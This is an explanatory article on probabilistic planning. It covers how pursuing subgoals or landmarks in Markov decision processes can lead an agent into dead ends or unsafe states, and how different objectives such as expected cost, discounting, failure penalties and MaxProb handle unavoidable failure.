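# Avoiding dead ends and unsafe states when probabilistic planning is split into subgoals

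## Planning under uncertainty, subgoals and dead ends

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a robot, a delivery fleet or a piece of software, can work out before acting which actions will bring it to a goal. In classical planning, the oldest form, every action has exactly one possible outcome, and a solution is a list of actions. In probabilistic planning, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the planner knows only how likely each one is. For example, a gripper may drop its block, or a tire may go flat.

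Planners of both kinds face search spaces that grow exponentially with the length of the solution. They often deal with this by using a series of intermediate targets, or subgoals, to split one long problem into several short ones. When outcomes are uncertain, however, the agent may reach a subgoal in a state from which it can't reach the final goal, or is unlikely to. For example, a driver who takes the quickest road to the next town may arrive with a flat tire and no spare, and so reach the subgoal but be unable to continue.

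### States, policies and histories

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions and, for each action a that applies in a state s, a probability Pr(s′ | s, a) of reaching each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. Each action also has a cost, often 1 per step. A stochastic shortest path problem adds a start state s₀ and a set of goal states, and the task is to reach a goal with the lowest expected cost.

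A list of actions no longer works as a solution, because the agent cannot know in advance which states it will reach. It needs a policy, a rule π that gives an action π(s) for each state s. The policy may be partial, covering only the states the agent could reach.

Running a policy produces a sequence of states, called a history, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *Probabilistic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of a robot that drives from location d1 to its goal, d4. The move from d1 to d2 always works. At d2 the road forks and the steering is unreliable, so the robot ends up at d3 with probability 0.8 and at d5 with probability 0.2. From d3 it always reaches d4. The history d1, d2, d3, d4 therefore has probability 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the policy also sends the robot from d5 to d4, the second history adds the remaining 0.2, and the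 robot is certain to reach the goal. If the policy instead sends it from d5 to some other place and stops there, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.8.

A policy can be certain to reach the goal even when the number of steps is not fixed. The same robot has a direct road from d1 to d4. Each attempt to take it succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot at d1. A policy that keeps trying reaches the goal with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, after two attempts on average. The robot could fail forever, but the probability of that is zero.

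### Dead ends and unsafe states

Write P*(s) for the highest probability of reaching the final goal that any policy achieves from state s. A dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0, which is the definition that Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use. An unsafe state is one with P*(s) < 1. Every dead end is therefore unsafe, but an unsafe state may still leave a fair chance of success. A safe policy reaches the goal from s₀ with probability 1. (Usage varies. Nau keeps "unsafe" for states strictly between the two extremes, so that a dead end is not an unsafe state; the wider sense is handier for a planner that has to avoid both.)

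Nau also distinguishes immediate dead ends, where no action applies, from deep ones, where the agent can keep acting, perhaps forever, but cannot reach the goal. Deep dead ends are much harder to notice because nothing about the state itself looks wrong.

A driving example shows how these definitions differ. Suppose that all roads are one-way, the car carries no spare tire, and each drive between neighboring towns ends in a flat with probability 0.5. The driver can always repair a flat in a town that stocks spares, but a flat in any other town ends the trip, except at the destination, where it does no harm. The short road passes through towns A and B, which have no spares, and the long road passes through C, D and E, which all do.

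On the short road, the car has to arrive at both A and B with its tires intact, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Being in A with a flat tire is a dead end. Being in A with good tires is unsafe but not a dead end, because the car reaches the goal from there half the time. Being in B with good tires is safe, because only the last drive remains. The long road succeeds with probability 1, so a policy that takes it is safe, and the dead ends on this map are avoidable.

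If C no longer has spares, the long road succeeds with probability 0.5 and the short one still with 0.25, and no policy does better than 0.5. Dead ends are then unavoidable, and the start state itself is unsafe. The long road is still the better choice under MaxProb, the objective of maximizing the probability of reaching the goal.

To guarantee reaching the goal, a planner must avoid all unsafe states, not only dead ends. If a policy enters an unsafe state s with probability p, it fails with probability at least p × (1 − P*(s)), whatever it does afterwards. In the first version of the map, the driver is no longer certain to reach the goal after setting off for A, although the car may still avoid a dead end by luck.

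Tireworld is a long-used test problem about a car that can get flat tires. *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014) describes the version from the 2006 planning competition, in which each move has a 40% chance of causing a flat, only some cities have a spare, and changing the tire works half the time. The unreliable tire change is harmless as long as the driver can try again, as with the robot's direct road. The danger comes entirely from where the spares are. A harsher version, triangle tireworld, raises the chance of a flat to 50% and lays out one-way roads in a triangle. On the 15-town map in Chan's *Goal Decomposition for Probabilistic Planning* (2026), the only safe solution takes the car from town 1 to town 9, at a corner, and then to town 15.

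The standard definition of a stochastic shortest path problem requires a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. As Kolobov and colleagues point out, this rules out all dead ends, even those a sensible agent would never reach. They first relax the definition to require such a policy only from the start state, which allows avoidable dead ends. Much of the field goes no further. For example, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in the textbook chapter *Planning with Probabilistic Models*, deal mostly with problems that have a safe solution. But Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, call unavoidable dead ends common, for instance where actions may fail or resources are limited. Someone building a planner should therefore not assume that dead ends are avoidable without checking, and the check can itself be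 hard.

### Subgoals and landmarks

A subgoal is an intermediate condition that the planner tries to make true on the way to the final goal. A person can write subgoals by hand, or a program can compute them. The best-studied kind of computed subgoal is the landmark, a condition that must hold at some point on every successful path. In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2014) give the example of a box that has to travel between two cities connected only by plane. The box must at some point be at the first city's airport, so being there is a landmark. If there are two planes, "the box is in plane 1" is not a landmark, because plane 2 would do as well, but "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is. Such either-or conditions are called disjunctive landmarks. In the car example, "the car is in A or C" is a disjunctive landmark because every successful trip passes through one of those towns.

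Landmarks also come with constraints on their order. Three kinds matter, for two landmarks φ and ψ:

- A natural ordering holds if, whenever ψ is true, φ was true at some earlier time.
- A necessary ordering holds if, every time ψ becomes true, φ was true in the step just before.
- A greedy-necessary ordering holds if φ was true in the step just before ψ became true for the first time.

Every necessary ordering is also greedy-necessary, and every greedy-necessary ordering is also natural. In an example from *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011), "block C is clear" comes necessarily before "the gripper holds block C", because a block can be picked up only when nothing is on top of it. In the parcel problem, the box must be in the truck just before it first gets to the airport. That ordering is greedy-necessary but not necessary, because a plane could later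 bring the box back to the same airport. The box must also be in that truck at some time before it reaches its final address in the other city, but it need not be there in the step just before, so this ordering is only natural. Programs that search for landmarks and orderings together tend to look for greedy-necessary orderings because, as Richter and Westphal note, doing so often lets them find many more landmarks.

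Finding all landmarks is impractical on large problems. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution. Practical programs therefore search simplified versions of the problem, such as one in which actions never undo anything, and use only the landmarks they find there.

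*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) defines a landmark in a probabilistic problem as a condition that holds at some time in every history that ends at the goal, for every policy. The definition leaves out histories that fail, since it would make no sense to require a landmark to hold in those too. It depends only on which transitions are possible, so "the car is in A or C" remains a landmark whether the chance of a flat is 1% or 99%. Meeting a landmark is necessary for success, but it is no evidence that the goal can still be reached.

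### Borrowing landmarks from a problem without chance

Chan and colleagues compute landmarks for a probabilistic problem by reusing programs written for classical problems. They first build the all-outcomes determinization, a version of the problem in which each possible outcome of an action becomes a separate action with a guaranteed effect. For example, "drive from A to B" becomes two actions, "drive from A to B and keep the tires" and "drive from A to B and get a flat", and the planner can choose either one.

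Every landmark of the determinized problem is also a landmark of the original problem. In any history that some policy can produce and that ends at the goal, each step is one possible outcome of the action the policy chose. The determinized problem has an action whose only effect is that outcome. In sequence, these actions form a classical plan that passes through the same states in the same order. A landmark of the determinized problem holds somewhere along every classical plan, so it also holds somewhere in the history. Because the states match at every step, the same argument shows that all three orderings carry over too.

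Determinization gives sound landmarks, but the plan it produces is a poor guide to risk. In the car example, the shortest plan for the determinized problem takes the short road and picks the "keep the tires" outcome every time, although the real car survives that road only once in four. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan describe a planner that solves a determinized problem, follows the plan, and plans again when something unexpected happens. An early version, which kept only the most probable outcome of each action, won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition. They acknowledge that the all-outcomes version treats all outcomes as equal and does not try to avoid actions with a real chance of ending in a dead end.

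### What subgoals can save

If a planner has b options at every step and the goal lies d steps away, a search that tries everything in order of distance examines on the order of b^d possibilities. If k subgoals, the last of them the final goal, divide the route into equal stretches, each stretch has length d/k and requires examining about b^(d/k) possibilities, for a total of about k·b^(d/k). With b = 3, d = 12 and k = 4, the direct search examines 3^12 = 531,441 possibilities, nearly 5,000 times as many as the 4 × 3^3 = 108 that the divided search examines.

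Chan and colleagues present the formula as an ideal best case, and its result depends heavily on the subgoals being evenly spaced. If the first subgoal is nine steps away and the other three follow at one step each, the total is 3^9 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19,692, which is still a large reduction but about 180 times the ideal figure. The formula also assumes that the planner has the subgoals in a workable order. In a probabilistic problem, it further assumes that the planner has a safe policy for each subgoal from every exit state in which the previous policy may have left the agent (an exit state is one in which the agent first achieves a subgoal and turns to the next).

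Measured gains in classical planning are less uniform. Hoffmann and colleagues ran existing planners inside a loop that gives them one landmark at a time, and tested this in eight domains. Two versions of the planner FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically. A third planner, LPG, improved in about half of the domains. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

### Monte Carlo tree search

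Many probabilistic planners choose one action at a time by simulation instead of computing a full policy. The most common method is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated trials, called rollouts, from the current state and builds a tree of the states visited. As Chan describes it, each rollout has four phases. The planner walks down the tree to a state with untried successors (selection), adds one of these to the tree (expansion), continues from there with fast and often random actions until it reaches an end or a depth limit (simulation), and uses the result to update the averages along the path (backpropagation). In the selection phase, the popular variant UCT takes the action with the highest UCB1 score, Q(s,a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the average result of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s,a) is the number of times the planner tried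 a there, and C sets the weight of exploration. For example, if C = √2 and, in 100 visits, one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another 0.5 over 10, their scores are about 0.92 and 1.46, so the planner picks the second, which it has tried less often. With results between 0 and 1 and this value of C, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action at the root falls to zero as the number of rollouts grows without limit. A real planner has to stop long before that, and when the goal is far away, few of its random simulations may reach it, so Q is averaged over few successes. Early rollouts are more likely to reach a subgoal a few steps away.

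## How reaching one subgoal can put the final goal out of reach

Given a list of subgoals φ₁, φ₂, …, φₖ, the last of which is the final goal, the simplest thing a planner can do is take them one at a time. Chan calls this procedure Sequential-Plan:

1. Find a policy that reaches φ₁ from the start state, and run it until φ₁ holds.
2. From the state the agent is now in, find a policy that reaches φ₂, and run it until φ₂ holds.
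3. Carry on in this way until φₖ holds.

In each round the planner searches only for a way to the current subgoal. This reduces the amount of search, but it also means the planner accepts whatever exit state it reaches without checking what the agent can do from there. Chan and colleagues call the procedure myopic and point out that it can fail even on problems that have a safe policy.

### Two ways to fail

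The agent may end up in a state from which it can't reach the final goal, like the driver who arrives in town A with a flat tire. Or it may end up in a state from which it can't reach the next subgoal, even if the final goal is still within reach. Suppose the goal is to set off a firework with a single match. "The match is lit" and "the fuse is burning" are both landmarks. A planner that has them in the wrong order aims for a burning fuse first, so it lights the match, lights the fuse, and lets the match burn out. Then it turns to "the match is lit", finds no way to achieve it, and gives up, even though the burning fuse is about to set off the firework.

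If the subgoals are true landmarks, this is the only form the second failure can take while the final goal is still reachable. If a landmark has not held yet and the agent can still reach the goal, the landmark must hold somewhere on the rest of the way, so the agent can reach it too. When the next landmark is out of reach, then, either the agent has already passed it or the agent is in a dead end. A planner can deal with the first case by keeping a record of every landmark that has held so far. Dead ends take more than bookkeeping. (Hand-written subgoals that are not landmarks lack this protection. The agent may be unable to reach the next one while a different route to the goal is wide open.)

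### Why a necessary landmark can still be dangerous

Every successful history contains every landmark, but some ways of achieving a landmark put the final goal at risk. The small problem below is an example.

| State | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | short | u |
| s0 | long | m |
| m | continue | v |
| u | the only action | the goal with probability 0.5, a dead end with probability 0.5 |
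| v | the only action | the goal |

The subgoal holds only in u and v. It is a landmark because every route to the goal passes through one of those two states. A planner that minimizes the number of steps to the subgoal goes to u, which takes one step instead of the two needed to reach v, but it then reaches the final goal only half the time. A safe policy goes through v and always reaches the goal, in three steps rather than the two that a successful run through u takes.

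The short route reaches the subgoal with probability 1 and at the lowest possible cost. The loss appears only in the second stage, where no policy could have prevented it, so someone who measured each stage's success rate separately would blame the second stage instead of the first.

State u is unsafe, since P*(u) = 0.5, but it is not a dead end, so a planner that checks its exit states only for dead ends would accept it. Landmark programs can't identify the safe route either. Every safe policy passes through m and v, but being in v is not a landmark, because some histories through u also reach the goal by chance.

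Determinization hides the danger because it lets the planner choose the outcome at u. The planner can then reach the goal in two steps through u or three steps through v, and a planner that looks for short plans goes through u. Yoon and colleagues note that the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan selects an action only if it begins some plan with a nonzero probability of reaching the goal, a condition the short route meets. The version that keeps only the most probable outcome removes the dead end from the problem if it is the less likely outcome. On the 2004 competition problems whose actions could lead to dead ends, both versions failed most of their trials. Other planners also struggled. On one of those problems, which involves exploding blocks, the all-outcomes version was the only planner to succeed at all.

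The risk of failure compounds over several stages. Suppose reaching the goal of this small problem starts a second copy of it, and reaching the second goal starts a third. A planner that always takes the short route gets through all three with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%, and saves three steps out of nine when it does. Even a planner with only a 5% chance of failing at each stage gets through ten stages with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A 95% chance of getting through all ten requires a failure chance of at most about 0.5% at each stage.

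A hasty choice of exit state often does less harm in classical planning than in probabilistic planning. In one of Chan's examples, the nearest state that satisfies a landmark lies on a detour, so the planner produces a longer plan. But classical problems can have dead ends too, and much of what is known about when subgoals are safe comes from classical planning.

### Guarantees for problems without chance

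Hoffmann and colleagues worked out when a classical planner can pursue landmarks one after another without getting stuck. They call their landmark loop disjunctive search control, and the planner inside it the base planner. The loop uses a graph whose nodes are the landmarks that do not hold at the start and whose arrows are the orders between them. A leaf is a landmark with no arrow leading into it. The loop runs as follows:

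1. Ask the base planner to make at least one of the current leaves true.
2. Add the resulting plan to the plan so far, and move to the state it leads to.
3. Delete the leaves that became true, together with their arrows, and go back to step 1 if any landmarks remain.
4. When the graph is empty, ask the base planner for the full final goal.

The whole loop fails if the base planner finds no plan in even one round. The loop requires the planner to satisfy at least one leaf, rather than all of them, because often no state satisfies them all.

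A complete base planner does not make the loop complete, because one of the smaller problems may have no solution. Theorem 8 in their paper gives conditions that rule this out. A landmark is recoverable if the planner can always make it true again after it becomes false. If the problem has a solution and no dead ends, and each landmark in the graph either is recoverable or has only necessary orders leading into it, then the loop with a complete base planner works through the entire graph without failing, and the last call finds a plan.

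The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the loop fails in some state s. Because the base planner is complete, no leaf is reachable from s. Take one leaf, L′. Since s is not a dead end, some plan leads from s to the goal, and that plan never makes L′ true. But L′ is a landmark, so it must have been true on the way to s. If L′ is recoverable, the planner can make it true again, which contradicts the claim that no leaf is reachable from s.

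If L′ is not recoverable, all orders leading into it are necessary. L′ can't have been a leaf when it first became true, or the loop would have deleted it then. So some landmark L that comes before L′ was still in the graph and first became true later. This is impossible, because a necessary order requires L to be true in the step just before L′. Hence s must be a dead end, but the problem has no dead ends.

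The last step assumes that L had never been true while it was still in the graph. This can fail in a graph that mixes both kinds of landmark, if L is recoverable and became true too early. The guarantee is more secure when either every landmark in the graph is recoverable, or every order is necessary and each plan stops as soon as a leaf holds. The firework planner meets neither condition, since nobody can relight the match and the order it used was wrong.

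Many standard test problems meet the conditions easily. In Blocksworld and in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, every action has a counterpart that undoes it, so there are no dead ends and every landmark is recoverable.

The loop rarely failed in the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. When it did, it usually failed early, and most failed rounds had started in a dead end. The leaves were rarely out of reach when the final goal was still reachable. Freecell, a solitaire card game in which a few wrong moves can block all further progress, was the only domain where the loop failed on problems that the base planner could solve alone. The table compares Freecell with Logistics for two versions of FF, showing the number of problems solved out of 120 with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

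| Domain | FF 1.0 alone | FF 1.0 in the loop | FF 2.3 alone | FF 2.3 in the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics (no dead ends) | 7 | 120 | 13 | 120 |
| Freecell (dead ends) | 72 | 57 | 74 | 59 |

Even in Freecell, the loop was much faster when it worked. On the problems with 13 cards per suit that FF 1.0 solved both ways, it averaged 54 seconds alone and 3 seconds in the loop. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that landmarks make FF's search greedier, so it either finishes quickly or gets stuck. However, most of the difference comes from problems that FF alone solved by starting a second, complete search after getting stuck, which the loop could not do. FF also became slightly more reliable in the loop when the graph contained only orders that were certain to hold, perhaps because the other orders had sometimes led it into dead ends.

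FF has the same limit, even though it doesn't use landmarks. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) describe its main search method, enforced hill-climbing, in *The FF Planning System*. FF estimates each state's distance from the goal. From the current state, it searches for the nearest state with a lower estimate, moves there, and does not backtrack. In effect, its next subgoal is always a state that looks closer to the goal.

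Hoffmann and Nebel prove that enforced hill-climbing always finds a solution if the problem has no dead ends. If the search from a state s finds no state with a lower estimate, it has examined every state reachable from s. Goal states have an estimate of 0, lower than any other state, so the search would have stopped at a goal if one were reachable. Therefore s is a dead end. The proof does not depend on the quality of the estimate, though a poor estimate may make the search much slower.

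Deciding whether a classical problem is free of dead ends is PSPACE-complete. Hoffmann and Nebel show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a problem has a solution. They add one action that applies in every state and restores the start state, so the agent can always begin again. The enlarged problem therefore has no dead ends exactly when the original problem has a solution. Faster tests can settle some cases, for example by finding, for every action, an action that undoes it. A problem may fail such a test and still have no dead ends, as the classical version of Tireworld does.

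Lipovetzky and Geffner report a similar limit in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, published in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Heuristics and Search for Domain-Independent Planning* (Haslum, Helmert and colleagues, 2012). Their planner, Serialized Iterated Width, searches until it finds a state that achieves one more part of the final goal than before, commits to that state and continues from there. It solved 819 of 1,150 benchmark problems, against 789 for a basic heuristic search. But when a problem has dead ends, the planner can miss a solution that exists, because it may commit to a state from which the goal is unreachable. In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle where a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, it solved 3 of 30 problems, while the heuristic search solved 23. Dead ends may not explain that whole gap, since more than a quarter of Sokoban's individual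 goals are unusually hard for this planner to reach.

### Subgoals that the planner has to undo

Subgoals can mislead a planner even when there are no dead ends. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if the planner can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved. The subgoals of putting each piece of a Rubik's Cube in place are not serializable. Every twist is reversible, so no position is a dead end, but once some pieces are in place, the player generally has to move them again to place the others.

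The number of subgoals achieved can be a poor measure of progress. Korf computed the exact distance from the solution for each of the roughly 3.7 million positions of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The average was 8.76 moves. He then grouped the positions by how many pieces were in place, and no group's average was even one move lower than the overall average.

Serializability depends on the choice of subgoals as well as on the problem. Korf notes that researchers had trouble with stacking blocks because they listed only which block goes on which. With the extra subgoal "the bottom block is on the table", a planner can build the stack from the bottom up without undoing anything.

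Hoffmann and colleagues encountered non-serializable subgoals when they tried a variant of their loop that kept each part of the final goal true once it was achieved. In various benchmarks, the loop failed because the achieved parts conflicted with later landmarks. The loop could fail without reaching a dead end, because the planner had forbidden the moves that would have let it continue.

Even when subgoals are serializable, some ways of achieving one may make the rest unachievable. The teaching slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* define a stronger property: two subgoals are trivially serializable, for a given class of plans, if every plan in the class for one of them extends to a plan for both. Even if this property holds in the determinized problem, it does not protect the agent once outcomes are random. In the s0 problem, with the landmark as the first subgoal and the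 final goal as the second, the determinized plans through u and v both extend to the goal, so every exit state looks acceptable. But only the plan through v extends to a policy that is certain to succeed in the real problem.

### What changes when outcomes are random

In a classical problem, P*(s) is always 0 or 1, so a state is unsafe exactly when it is a dead end. When outcomes are random, P*(s) can take any value from 0 to 1, so a state can be unsafe even if the goal is reachable from it.

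Part of the classical guarantees still holds. If no reachable state in a finite MDP is a dead end, then no reachable state is unsafe. From each of these states, some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal in at most N steps, where N is the number of states. If p is the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome, an agent that tries to follow such a sequence reaches the goal with probability at least pᴺ. If an outcome takes it off course, it tries again from its current state. The probability of failing j times in a row is at most (1 − pᴺ)ʲ, which approaches zero as j grows. State u is therefore unsafe only because a dead end can be reached from it.

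The same argument works for recoverable landmarks. If the agent always has some chance of making a landmark true again after losing it, some policy does so with probability 1. The reasoning behind Theorem 8 therefore also applies to an MDP in which no outcome leads to a dead end and every landmark is recoverable, as long as the base planner finds policies that are certain to reach a leaf. But random outcomes make these conditions much easier to break.

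The agent has to be able to undo an action's accidental effects as well as its intended ones. In one of Chan's examples, an attempt to stack a block fails 20% of the time and the block falls onto the table, but the agent can pick it up and try again. A single irreversible outcome of one action, however unlikely, is enough to create dead ends in a problem that would be fully reversible without chance. This happens in a harsher version of the same domain, where the block may explode instead.

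The condition on the base planner is also harder to meet in probabilistic planning. In classical planning, a complete planner finds a sequence of actions whenever one exists, and the sequence works when the agent carries it out. The same planner is still complete for the determinized problem, but its plan may work only if the actions happen to have the outcomes it assumes. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't meet the condition either, because with a limited number of rollouts it may miss a policy that is certain to reach the subgoal.

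Finally, the argument about repeated attempts holds only if time is unlimited. Chan's experiments, for example, stop each run after 200 actions. Under such a limit, an agent that would be certain to succeed eventually may run out of actions first. If the limit is part of the problem, the state should include the number of actions left, and a state with too few left to reach the goal is a dead end.

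### Chaining policies safely

Chan and colleagues give a sufficient condition under which Sequential-Plan works in any MDP, with or without dead ends. Let X₀ contain only the start state, and let Xᵢ be the set of exit states in which policy πᵢ may leave the agent after starting from a state in Xᵢ₋₁. The condition is that, for every i, πᵢ reaches φᵢ with probability 1 from every state in Xᵢ₋₁. Running π₁, π₂, …, πₖ in turn then reaches the final goal with probability 1, because no stage can end in a state from which the next policy might fail.

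The s0 problem has two stages, the subgoal and then the final goal. If π₁ takes the short route, X₁ = {u}, and no π₂ reaches the goal from u with certainty. If π₁ takes the long route, X₁ = {v}, and some π₂ reaches the goal from v with certainty.

When a chain of policies falls short of the condition, a recursion gives its exact chance of success. (Chan uses one of the same form for expected cost.) Write Vᵢ(x) for the probability of reaching the final goal from state x after achieving subgoal i, with Vₖ(x) = 1. Then

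Vᵢ₋₁(x) = Σ Pr(πᵢ leaves the agent in y, starting from x) × Vᵢ(y),

where the sum runs over the exit states y in Xᵢ. In the example V₁(u) = 0.5 and V₁(v) = 1, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.5 by the short route and 1 by the long one. What counts is where each policy leaves the agent, as well as whether it achieves its subgoal.

The condition is hard to meet mainly because it covers every exit state, including very unlikely ones. A subgoal usually fixes only a few facts. "The car is in C" leaves open the state of its tires, the fuel in its tank and the position of everything else. If 20 independent yes-or-no facts remain open, over a million states satisfy the subgoal. Suppose a stage ends 1% of the time in a state from which the rest of the plan works only half the time. That adds a 0.5% chance of failure, which is all that the ten-stage planner with a 95% target can allow per stage.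 A planner that relies on a few hundred simulated runs will reach such an exit state in only a handful of them.

Another difficulty is that Sequential-Plan works forwards from the start, but the information it needs has to be worked out backwards from the final goal. To choose π₁ well, the planner has to know from which states φ₂ is certain to be reachable. The agent must then be able to reach φ₃ from where it achieves φ₂, and so on up to the final goal. A planner could compute the unsafe states in advance, but on a large problem that may take as much search as the subgoals were meant to save.

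A fixed list of subgoals may itself be an obstacle to the final goal. Chan shows that the best order for a set of landmarks can depend on how random actions turn out, so no single order is best in every run. He proves that a lowest-cost order exists, but only for a given set of policies, each certain to reach its landmark from every state. This assumption excludes states from which some landmark can't be reached.

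If the start state is unsafe, no chain can meet the condition, because a chain that met it would be a safe policy. The planner's designer then has to choose an objective other than certain success.

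## Choosing an objective when failure cannot be ruled out

The usual objective in a stochastic shortest path problem is to minimize expected cost. This objective cannot rank policies when all of them may lead to a dead end, because an agent stuck there accumulates cost forever, and any chance of infinite cost makes the expected cost infinite. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions. One reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/4, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. The second action is better, but both have infinite expected cost.

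If dead ends add no cost, the expected cost is finite but can be badly misleading, because a policy that fails early accumulates little cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) gives an example with some negative costs in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, where the policy with the lowest expected cost reaches the goal only 5% of the time, while two others reach it 95% of the time.

Expected cost still works when dead ends are avoidable from the start state. Kolobov and colleagues call this class SSPADE (stochastic shortest path with avoidable dead ends). Every policy that risks a dead end has an infinite expected cost, so the planner picks the safe policy with the lowest expected cost. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the cost estimate of every state, does not converge because the estimates for dead ends keep growing. Heuristic search, which examines only states that seem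 promising from the start state, can still find the best policy because the estimates for dead ends soon grow high enough that the search avoids them. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still assumes that a safe policy exists.

A planner that assigns infinite cost to failure will accept any finite cost to eliminate even a tiny risk of failure. For example, suppose policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at a cost of 2, and policy B reaches it with certainty at a cost of 20. The planner chooses B because A's chance of failure makes its expected cost infinite.

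### What discounting hides

A common fix is to discount future costs. The planner multiplies a cost incurred t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so every total is finite. But as Teichteil-Königsbuch points out, a dead end with a cost of α per step then has a total cost of α/(1 − γ). If α = 1, this hidden penalty is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

Suppose A takes 2 steps, B takes 20, and a failed run accrues a penalty of 1 per step forever. The planner then prefers B only if γ¹⁸ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.994. It chooses A at γ = 0.99 and B at γ = 0.995. Someone who sets γ to 0.99 out of habit therefore accepts a 10% chance of failure without deciding to.

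The right discount factor γ depends on the problem. On Teichteil-Königsbuch's test problems, discounting gave the highest goal probability with any γ above 0.95 in triangle tireworld and any γ above 0.3 in the exploding blocks domain, but nobody could have known these thresholds in advance. He also built a grid problem in which even γ above 0.99 was not enough. One route to the goal is safer, but an agent that gets stuck on it incurs a cost of 4 per move from then on, compared with 2 on the riskier route. A larger γ increases both long-run costs by the same factor, so the safer route still scores worse unless it fails less than half as often.

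A limit on the length of a run has a similar effect. If the planner minimizes the average number of steps and stops failed runs after 200, A averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8 steps and the planner chooses B. With a limit of 100 steps, A averages 11.8 and the planner chooses A.

### Putting a price on failure

The designer can set the penalty openly instead. If a failed run costs D and nothing else, A has an expected cost of 1.8 + 0.1D, so B wins only if D exceeds 182. (If the failed run also pays the 2 that A costs, the threshold is 180.)

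Kolobov and colleagues show that penalizing only dead ends, with a penalty D, can assign a higher expected cost to a state that can still reach the goal than to a dead end. For example, a state's only action might cost ε(D + 1) and lead to the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise to a dead end. The state's expected cost is then ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than the dead end's cost of D. Raising D doesn't help, because the state's cost rises with it.

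Their solution lets the agent give up in any state for a penalty of D, which caps the cost of every state at D. They call the resulting class fSSPUDE, for a finite penalty with unavoidable dead ends. It is as easy to solve as an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, because giving up works like one more action that is certain to end the run. However, the best policy may now include giving up while the goal is still reachable, so anyone measuring how often the agent reaches the goal has to count those runs as failures.

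A finite penalty makes sense when the loss from failure can be given a finite value. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has a ticket for a concert in another city and can take either a very expensive private jet or a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) applies this approach to robot navigation. A robot that collides with a moving obstacle enters a crash state with a known penalty.

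D is hard to choose when failure has no natural penalty. For any one problem, a large enough D makes the planner put goal probability first, but no single D is large enough for every problem. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that the planner prefers the safer of two policies whenever D is larger than the safer policy's expected cost divided by the difference in goal probability. For A and B that gives 20/0.1 = 200, close to the exact threshold. If A failed only once in a thousand runs, it would give 20,000.

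Below the threshold, D is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail. In one of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, where D is 4, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. Both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may pick either. In their experiments on problems from two competition domains, a guess of D = 500 always produced a policy that also had the highest possible probability of reaching the goal. That is encouraging, but the result depended on someone inspecting each problem first.

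### Probability first, cost second

MaxProb ignores cost, so it doesn't need a penalty for failure. It ranks B above A, and would still do so if A succeeded 99.9999% of the time. It also ranks a one-step route and a thousand-step route equally if both are certain to reach the goal.

This indifference can even stop the agent from reaching the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch describes a start state where the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 0.95 and one of the available actions does nothing. Doing nothing leaves that probability unchanged, so the action looks as good as any other. A planner that always breaks the tie in favor of this action never leaves the start state.

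The natural remedy is a dual, or lexicographic, criterion, which selects the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues use this criterion to define the class iSSPUDE, where the penalty for failure is infinite. Their example is climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end means death. Teichteil-Königsbuch independently proposed essentially the same objective under the name S3P. If every action has a positive cost, this criterion no longer allows a policy of doing nothing forever.

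Both versions average cost over successful runs only. To compute this average, Kolobov and colleagues first find P* for every state and keep only the actions that achieve it. They then multiply each transition probability Pr(s′ | s, a) by P*(s′)/P*(s), which gives the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually succeeds. The new problem has no dead ends, so a planner can minimize expected cost as usual.

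Ignoring the cost of failed runs is questionable when failure can be slow. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time. The first costs 5 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails, and the second costs 6 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. iSSPUDE picks the first because it ignores the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch's later criterion, MCMP (minimum cost given maximum probability), also puts goal probability first but counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. MCMP therefore picks the second policy, which has an average cost of 5.5, compared with 9.5 for the first.

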